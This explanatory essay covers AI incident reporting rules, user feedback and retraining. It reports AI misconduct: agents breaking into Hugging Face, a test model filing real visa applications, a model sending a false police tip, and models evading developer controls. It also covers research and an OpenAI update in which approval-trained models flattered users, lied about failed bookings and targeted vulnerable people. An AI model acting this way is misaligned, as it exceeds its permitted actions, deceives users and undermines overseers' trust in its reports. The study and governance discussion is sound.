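Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has required manufacturers and operators, under a standing order, to report crashes involving vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles with driver assistance that steers and brakes while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This stops a company from leaving out a crash on the grounds that the software handed control back to the driver just before the collision.

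Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, but an amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five. The five-day deadline applied to crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies had to report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly if the property damage exceeded $1,000. For vehicles with driver assistance, the amendment ended the requirement to report crashes whose only consequence was that a vehicle needed towing.

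These triggers are easy to apply because they depend only on whether the software was on and whether an airbag inflated, not on whether the software was at fault. The regulator therefore also receives reports of crashes that the software did nothing to cause, and its staff must separate these from the rest.

Under the order, the company writes its own incident report. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and so omitted the software's most dangerous action, driving on with a person underneath. The company later agreed to pay a penalty of $1.5 million.

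NHTSA publishes the reports but warns against ranking companies by them. A manufacturer whose cars send data back to it will learn of crashes that a competitor never hears about, so better monitoring can make a company look worse. The reports also don't give the distance each fleet has driven. The order doesn't require reports of near misses, such as when a self-driving car brakes too late and a cyclist swerves out of its way, although the software's error may be the same as in a fatal crash.

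### The rules for AI at the end of 2026

The main reporting duties that bear on AI differ most in what triggers a report.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to national authority | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Provider to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
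| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer to national cybersecurity team | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later |
| California, SB 53 | Developer to state emergency office | One of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer to the state | Safety incident | 72 hours |

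Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, so the time limits in the table are maximums. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

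Software that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service might give a man with chest pain a low priority, so that the ambulance arrives late and he dies on 1 March. Nobody connects his death with the software until the service reviews the call on 20 March. The ten days run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident. An event is a serious incident only if the system led to the harm, so the provider can argue that the period began on 20 March and ends on 30 March. If the service never reviews its calls, the period may never begin.

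The hospital's alert would mostly fall outside this procedure. If the alert counts as a medical device, the company reports a patient's death under the EU's device rules and uses Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental-rights law.

It is unclear when the reporting duty starts, for the same reason as with the monitoring duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus law, postpones the high-risk rules but does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. The reporting duty probably has little effect until those rules apply.

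Companies also lack final guidance. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft only that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that comments were due by 7 November and that a final version would follow, but the guidance still appears to be a draft. Companies need it because the definition of a serious incident is loose. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported broad criticism from industry that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

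#### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents "and possible corrective measures to address them", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Including corrective measures connects the reports to design more closely than a notice of harm alone would. A voluntary code of practice adds time limits, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health.

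The lawyer Maarten Herbosch points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a particular purpose and never adapted it to models. "Property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects, he explains, so a model that breaks into a company's servers may cause no reportable harm. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but they do not bind companies or courts. It is also unsettled whether the duty covers near misses or models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI told the AI Office when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but it had not reported an earlier event in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages.

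The Commission has begun to ask AI companies for information about incidents that it had not received. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their safety practices in response.

Some AI products may also fall under EU cybersecurity law. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product (ENISA, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available or, for a severe security incident, a month after the notification due within 72 hours. One platform passes each notification to the authorities of all the member states concerned. These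 deadlines are stricter than the AI Act's, but the rules cover attacks on a product, not mistakes by it.

#### California, New York and Washington

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*), and the law took effect at the start of 2026. Its four categories of reportable incident set a high threshold. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. "Catastrophic risk" counts only once it has caused harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Deception by a model to get round its developer's controls counts if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

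The legal research group LawAI objects in its *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that a developer cannot judge that last condition with confidence. A developer has to report only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The state may not pass the reports on to other developers whose models could fail in the same way.

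The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives the Act's limit for reporting an incident as 72 hours. Among the AI-specific laws in the table, only the EU's two-day limit and California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger are shorter. A bill in Congress would override New York's and California's reporting rules.

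*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes several federal steps taken within days of each other in October 2026. The White House's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. The next day, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

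The three agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator had set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into it. The agencies define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and they offer channels for reporting both.

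Hoefer gives the example of a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and over the summer it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. If reporting were required only for death, injury or property damage, nobody would have had to report this, but a designer would want to know that the model looks for a live page when a test page is broken.

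Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows a weakness in reporting deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident. In July a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of the delay. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, and even a strict deadline would not have shortened that part. LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they cannot avoid the duty to report by not looking.

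### What the reports contain

Medical devices offer the best evidence of what mandatory reporting produces, because US manufacturers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions for decades. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file about 90% of the device reports the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives.

In *More than algorithms*, Lyell and colleagues (2023) examined 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Harm had occurred in 16% of them. Most of the rest described hazards, and only 4% were near misses in which someone had intervened to prevent harm, a much smaller share than in the hospital study, where most reported events were harmless. The most common cause, in 82% of the reports, was the data that went into the device, such as a poor image. Mistakes in using the device made up only 7%, but they were four times as likely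 to have harmed someone. Designers who ranked problems only by frequency would give the least attention to the most harmful kind.

Many incident reports don't contain enough information for a designer to tell whether the AI contributed. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices with AI functions. They judged that the AI might have contributed in 108 cases, and that another 148 reports, about a third of the total, had too little information to tell. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked at reports on some 950 devices and found that nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. The other devices probably had failures that were not reported.

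People are especially unlikely to report an alert that never appeared. A doctor treating a patient for sepsis has no reason to think of software that displayed nothing. The Michigan researchers had to compare the scores from Epic's sepsis model with patient records to discover how often it missed cases.

Public databases of AI incidents have a wider scope but weaker data. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database, which all rely on submissions from the public. The OECD runs a monitor that collects cases from news reports. Wei and Heim consider the databases a good start, but note that they often lack the details needed to learn from an event. They add that neither companies nor governments have done much to support them. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Journalists are also more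 likely to write about a chatbot that insults a celebrity than about an alert that fails to flag patients taking one kind of drug.

The count of reports in any such database depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose a database holds 40 reports on one hospital alert and ten on a competitor. The first has run 400,000 times, and staff report half of its incidents, so it has had 80, or two per 10,000 uses. The competitor has run 50,000 times, and staff report a tenth of its incidents, so it has had 100, or 20 per 10,000 uses. The competitor has a quarter of the reports but ten times the incident rate, and readers of the database can't tell because they see only the number of reports.

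A rise in reported incidents over time is just as ambiguous, since it may mean more accidents, more users or more attentive journalists. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes the distance its cars travel, so outsiders can work out a crash rate. Few other AI companies give a comparable figure. Even without one, a database can show that a particular failure is possible and roughly how it happens. A single good report may be enough to alert a designer who had never thought of that failure.

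### Proposals for wider duties

In September 2026, after several cases of AI agents breaking out of test environments, the research organisation GovAI published a set of proposals titled *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It argues that existing reporting duties did not bring these events to light. The public learned of them from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies' own announcements, and companies that agents had broken into. Californian officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold. The EU's rules don't require an outside investigation, and they don't require developers to routinely share what they learned.

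GovAI would make near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, since a company that finds an agent intruding on its servers may not know whose it is. It would specify which data developers must keep and require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that the repairs were made and that the lessons reached other companies. To encourage early and frank reports, GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which shield those who report from some penalties.

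LawAI's amendments for California are similar but focus on what triggers a report. A developer would report unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, or a model's evasion of its developer's controls, whether or not harm followed. These events are observable, like the inflation of an airbag. The duty would also cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. It now covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and LawAI expects that models below that threshold will soon be as capable as today's best.

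The most obvious drawback of wider reporting duties is the volume of reports. Suppose an authority receives ten reports of harm a year and each takes an analyst two hours. If near misses are 300 times as common and companies report them all, the authority gets another 3,000 reports and needs about 6,000 more hours, the work of three or four people. Companies would need even more time, because they have to find, describe and check each event. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can overwhelm an authority with reports of little use. One hospital's alert would produce 365 near misses a year from the same fault, though the first five would be enough to identify it.

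This objection is weaker if software can sort the reports. Language models already group millions of chatbot conversations by topic, and sorting a few thousand incident reports is a much smaller task. People would still have to decide which groups matter.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer notes that a frank report may record what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Designers elsewhere need these facts, but a lawyer suing the company can use them too. A company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers rewrite the report, which may then lose the technical explanation. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch suggests going further, with a safe harbour like aviation's, or at least a promise from the AI Office to treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith, though neither would stop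 a private claim for damages.

Compulsory reporting of near misses would also depart from the usual practice in the industries that Wei and Heim studied, where such reports are mostly voluntary and carry no penalty. An authority can check whether a company reported a death, but it will rarely know about a near miss that the company kept to itself. A company that reports honestly therefore bears the cost and legal risk of doing so, and looks less safe than a competitor that hides its near misses. It seems more workable to legally require reports only of events that leave a trace, such as a death, a stolen model or a break-in, and to collect other reports through a protected channel outside the regulator. The railways' experience suggests that even this channel could fail if companies see that their reports change nothing.

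## Ratings, complaints and appeals from users

Most people who use an AI system never file an incident report, but they may click a thumbs-down button, write to customer service or appeal a decision the system made about them.

Suppose a city uses software to decide applications for housing benefit and a chatbot to answer questions about the rules. A woman with two part-time jobs asks the chatbot whether she qualifies, and it tells her she does. If she clicks the thumbs-up, her rating records that she liked the answer, but not why, or whether the answer was true. The software then rejects her application because it has counted one of her wages twice. If she writes to the city that her income looks wrong, her complaint describes a specific problem that a designer can investigate, even if she has mistaken the cause. If she appeals, she has to argue that the decision is wrong, and an official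 has to answer her. An appeal takes the most work of the three, but it is also the most likely to include a reason.

### Who responds and who stays silent

Users rate very few replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, for nine weeks. They had about 6,300 conversations with it and rated about 200 of its replies, or 0.6% of all turns. Sharma and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that people who click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons in Anthropic's Claude are a self-selected group, who may respond mostly to answers that were notably helpful or notably bad. Users also give feedback in words as they chat, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that praise is rare in this feedback and that criticism is common in later turns. Users whose question has been answered usually leave without comment, as do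 users who received a wrong answer and believed it.

If unhappy users are more likely to respond, the ratings will make a system look worse than it is. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulated a system that satisfied users in 62.5% of interactions, and assumed that dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond. With the full tenfold difference throughout, the share of positive ratings would be

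0.625 / (0.625 + 10 × 0.375) ≈ 14%.

The tenfold difference is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for most products. A fall in the share from one month to the next can still be informative if the same sorts of people keep clicking.

Complaints take more effort than ratings, and people differ in how much effort they can spare and in whether they expect an answer. Good evidence on this comes from city services. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York and Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems three times as fast as others. In New York, reporting rates rose with income, education, population density and the share of residents who were white. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared New York buildings in similar physical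 condition and found that residents of some neighbourhoods seemed not to use the city's complaint line even when they had trouble with heating or hot water, and that command of the language was one factor.

The same pattern in complaints about the benefit software could badly mislead the city. Suppose the software decides 10,000 applications from each of two districts.

| | Northside | Southside |
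|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections | 200 | 400 |
| Share of those people who complain | 30% | 10% |
| Complaints | 60 | 40 |

Southside has twice as many errors but a third fewer complaints, because people there are a third as likely to complain about an error. A group with more errors will make fewer complaints whenever the gap in willingness to complain is larger than the gap in error rates.

It also affects which fault the designers repair. Suppose the errors in the two districts have different causes, and the designers have time to halve the errors in only one. Halving Northside's errors would prevent 100 wrong rejections and 30 complaints, while halving Southside's would prevent 200 wrong rejections but only 20 complaints. A team that measures its success by complaints will choose Northside, though that repair helps half as many people.

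Liu and colleagues found a way to separate the number of problems from residents' willingness to report them. Once a first call shows that a tree is down, the researchers count further calls about it until the city inspects it. If ten fallen trees attract five further calls over a combined 50 days, residents report each tree at a rate of 0.1 calls a day, and the average tree lies there for ten days before anyone calls. The method needs several people who could report the same event, but a wrongly rejected benefit application concerns only one household. For the benefit software, the city would therefore have to check a random sample of decisions from each district. In 1,000 decisions from each, it would expect to find about 20 wrong rejections in Northside and 40 in Southside.

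### People the system judges but does not serve

The applicant can rate the chatbot she uses, but not the software that rejected her, because that software's users are the city's officials. She receives only a letter, which may not mention software at all. The company that built the software sells it to the city and has no contact with her. Even if she appeals and wins, the official can correct her income figure without the company ever hearing about the error.

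Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, call people in her position "decision subjects". They argue that public-sector AI should be contestable, meaning open and responsive to disputes throughout its life, with a dialogue between decision subjects and the system's operators. They want operators to use disputes to improve the system as well as to settle individual cases, and to monitor disputes for signs of flaws that affect many people.

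Their proposal builds on an earlier framework by Alfrink and others. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) summarises that framework as five features of a system and six practices in developing it. The features include explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system as a whole. An explanation should justify the decision as well as describe how the software reached it, and the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision. The framework also lets groups dispute decisions, because someone who knows only about her own rejection cannot tell whether the software treats everyone with two jobs in the same way. Some of the practices begin before the system exists, when the people it will be used to assess can still dispute which data it should use.

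Appeals may help designers only if the form asks officials to record why a decision was reversed. An entry such as "wages counted twice" identifies the fault, while "decision reversed" only adds to a count of errors.

Little evidence supports these proposals. In five workshops held by Alfrink and colleagues, 18 practitioners redesigned an existing public system to make it more contestable and produced ten design concepts. The workshops tested whether designers could use the ideas, not whether the people subject to decisions would get better ones. *Contestable Camera Cars* acknowledges that nobody had validated the framework and that it gave practitioners too little guidance and too few examples.

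### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot providers can learn from users much more easily, because they can train models directly on users' ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

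A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how OpenAI trains a model first on examples of good responses and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The signals measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights affect the result. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

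An invented example shows how this can happen even if the primary signal itself stays the same. Say that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

At a weight of 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer 0.66. At 0.4, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering answer 0.72. Above a weight of one third, the flattering answer scores higher, so training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI did not disclose the weights it used.

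Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions. The results were generally good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of people on the old one, and the users seemed to like the new version. Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the favourable evaluation and A/B test results and decided to launch.

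The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI's measures in these tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded the model for earning good thumbs ratings, so a high score on them was not independent evidence that the model had improved. In OpenAI's account, only the testers provided evidence that pointed towards the problem without depending on users' approval.

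The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could move much faster than the hospitals using Epic's sepsis model because it ran its own model and saw how a very large number of people were using it.

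OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and announced several changes to its release process. It would treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and release some updates to volunteers first. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its first statement had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to let users choose among several personalities.

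This explanation comes from the company itself, which described it as an early assessment. Several things changed at once, so the episode cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Training a model to win approval

Experiments can isolate the effect of ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training models only on approval from simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to produce more replies like those that earned a thumbs-up and fewer like those that earned a thumbs-down, collected new conversations with the changed model, and repeated the process until its ratings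 stopped rising.

The experiments used four settings, with 128,000 opening situations in all. In one, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acted as a therapist for users who talked about temptations such as drugs or theft, and it learned to encourage them to give in. In the other two, it learned to play down the dangers of harmful actions users were considering, and to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

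At first every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly rewarded sound advice. The other 2% rewarded encouragement, and their background details suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, giving harmful encouragement to the 2% and behaving properly with the rest. Cues other than gullibility also produced this effect. Once a model gets good ratings from 98% of users for good advice, it can raise its score further only by learning what pleases the other 2%.

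This makes the fault hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of theirs. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, on which the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Mixing in conversations from safety training, up to 75% of the data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having a second model remove harmful-looking conversations before training often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the lies about successful bookings. But the model then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

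Real users might not behave like the simulated ones, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings were unrealistic. Similar behaviour also emerged in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that training a model on approval alone can lead it to deceive and to single out susceptible people. It did not measure how often this happens in products, where approval is one of several reward signals.

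### How agreeable answers affect users

Studies with real people have since measured how agreeable answers affect users and how users rate them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

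The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of their conduct. Those who used the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". A designer who saw only the ratings would conclude that the sycophantic model gave better advice.

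The comparison model criticised the user, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral model that set out several perspectives without taking sides. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some of whom used no AI, those with the sycophantic model felt better after each conversation and found it more helpful than those with the neutral one. They also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. A rating at the end of a conversation could not have revealed this difference.

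In a separate experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging model were more likely to praise its objective advice. If users can choose among several personalities, as OpenAI proposed, many may therefore choose a sycophantic one.

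Accuracy can suffer too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. On neutral questions, all four were right 53% to 54% of the time. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer on a test of truthfulness, the version told to prioritize accuracy finished with 81.9% correct, the default with 59.6% and the most sycophantic with 8.7%.

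In the first of two user studies, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version of the model. The accurate version was rated 3.66 out of five for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. Satisfaction was 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the default. But neither sycophantic version was rated significantly better than the default, which already agreed with users often, so more flattery may not win more approval past a certain point. In the second study, 198 people used the model's feedback to revise emails, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ measurably between versions.

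Naveed and Fain tested accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also could not tell whether users disliked the accurate version because they disagreed with it or because of its tone. If users disliked only the tone, a designer could make that version warmer without making it less accurate.

### What users want and what should guide the system

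Feedback can reflect what users want in the moment but not the reasons that ought to guide the system. The person booking a ticket wants to travel, but her thumbs-up records her relief at hearing that she has a seat. A model trained on that rating learns to produce relief. Approval usually accompanies a good answer, just as snow usually accompanied the wolves in the pictures, but a system that responds to approval alone does not meet the tracking condition.

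Designers should not ignore what users like, because approval is sometimes fair evidence that the system did what it should. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day, for example, may know exactly what she is asking for, and a provider that insists on correcting her is being paternalistic. The booking case is different because the user would withdraw her approval if she knew the facts. Quarrels are harder to judge, since the user may remain pleased with advice that leaves someone else without an apology, and that person cannot rate the advice.

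Providers can still use ratings to find conversations to review. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a person who reads the conversation may discover what. Using ratings this way puts less pressure on the model to please than training on them does, but it misses users who were content with a wrong answer. Some of those users would answer differently if the provider asked them again later, as a traveller might after reaching the airport and finding that she has no ticket.

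## Retraining a system on data from its own use

Besides ratings, a provider can train a model on other records of its use, such as the patients an alert scored, the suggestions programmers accepted from a coding assistant, or the crimes officers found where policing software sent them. Retraining means training a model again, often on records like these. It can be the fastest way to change a system's design in response to its use, because nobody has to write a report or explain a fault first. But it can also run without anyone making a decision along the way, and the records may describe conditions that the system helped to create.

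### Seven steps and the decisions in them

Suppose the company that makes the hospital alert retrains it every month on records from its customers' wards. This involves logging, selecting and labelling the records, training a new version, comparing it with the old one, releasing it in stages and, if something goes wrong, rolling it back. Software can carry out every step. Someone still decides what the software will do, but does so before seeing the data.

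What the software logs limits how it can later be retrained. Besides the readings and the score, an engineer can choose to record whether a nurse responded and what treatment the patient received. If the software keeps only its default fields, the company cannot go back later and observe what happened on the wards.

The company then selects records for training. An analyst might leave out a hospital whose laboratory system was faulty, or drop all records from before the heart patients moved in. If a script simply takes all records from the past six months, nobody makes these choices or considers whether one unusual winter should influence the next version.

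Labelling adds to each record the answer the model should have given. Doctors could read every chart, but it takes less work to apply a rule, such as counting patients as dangerously ill if staff moved them to intensive care within a day. That rule wrongly counts patients who died on the ward as not dangerously ill. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a coding assistant that records a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds. If the programmer stops to answer the phone, the assistant records a rejection even though the suggestion may have been good. When labelling is automatic, no one reviews the cases in which a sensible person would disagree with the rule.

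In training, people choose how much a missed patient should count relative to a false alarm. On an average day the alert makes seven errors, six false alarms and one miss. An alert that never flagged anyone would make only five errors, all of them misses, because 95 patients in 100 stay well. An automatic search for the version with the fewest errors could therefore end with an alert that never flags anyone, unless someone had first decided that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

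The developer should compare the new version with the old one on cases that were not used in training. Alenezi describes this step as a gate. The developer sets limits for acceptable results, then estimates from a sample whether the new version stays within them. The gate is sound at the 5% level if an unacceptable version has at most a 5% chance of passing. A person at this step can also examine patients for whom the two versions give different results, and can reject a version that does better on average but worse for young patients. An automatic gate checks only what someone thought to measure, and no launch test for GPT-4o's April 2025 update measured sycophancy.

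Some developers use a language model to judge new versions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on planned changes sets no validation standard for such judges. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change that a judge selected.

Stored cases cannot fully predict live behaviour, so companies often release a new version in stages. It may first run silently, as the second sepsis model did at Mass General Brigham, and then go to a few wards before the rest. Between stages, people can decide how long to wait and whose patients get the new version first. For the alert, a stage shorter than the 30-day outcome delay would produce flags but no outcomes. A script that widened the release after a week without complaints would count the lack of complaints as success. Alenezi reserves human approval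 for consequential cases, so someone has to decide beforehand which cases are consequential.

Rolling back to the old model may not restore the old behaviour. Alenezi would have engineers roll back the whole configuration, including the code and data transformations on which the model depends. An automatic rollback is fast, but it might withdraw a good version because flags doubled during a real outbreak, an increase that ward staff could have explained. The records that a bad version produced stay in the log after it is withdrawn, and they go into the next round of training unless someone removes them.

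### When predictions change the outcome

Suppose 40% of patients with a certain combination of fever and fast pulse become dangerously ill if nobody intervenes, and 10% do if a nurse intervenes early. The alert flags anyone whose estimated risk is above 25%. Its first version, trained on records from before the hospital had an alert, estimates these patients' risk at 40% and flags them. Nurses intervene, and only 10% fall ill. The company retrains the system on the new records, so the second version estimates the risk for such patients at 10% and doesn't flag them. Without early intervention, 40% fall ill again, and the third version, trained on those records, resumes flagging. Each version fits its training data but predicts the wrong risk once it is in use. An analyst could stop the cycle by treating the patients whom nurses helped as a separate group, but only if the log records who they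 were.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. One of their examples is a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it expects him to default, which makes default more likely. In the simplest version of this case, θ is the percentage of borrowers who the bank predicts will default, and the percentage who do default averages

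a + eθ.

Here a is the percentage who would default if the bank predicted no risk at all, and e is the number of points that each predicted point adds. When the bank retrains on the results, its next prediction is this average:

θ(next) = a + eθ.

With a = 10, e = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, the next predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. They level off at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Each retraining halves the remaining distance, so after eight rounds the prediction is within a tenth of a point of 20. With e = 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and under the formula they grow without limit. At a real bank, they would stop growing once every borrower had defaulted.

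Most models have many parameters instead of one number. For these, Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

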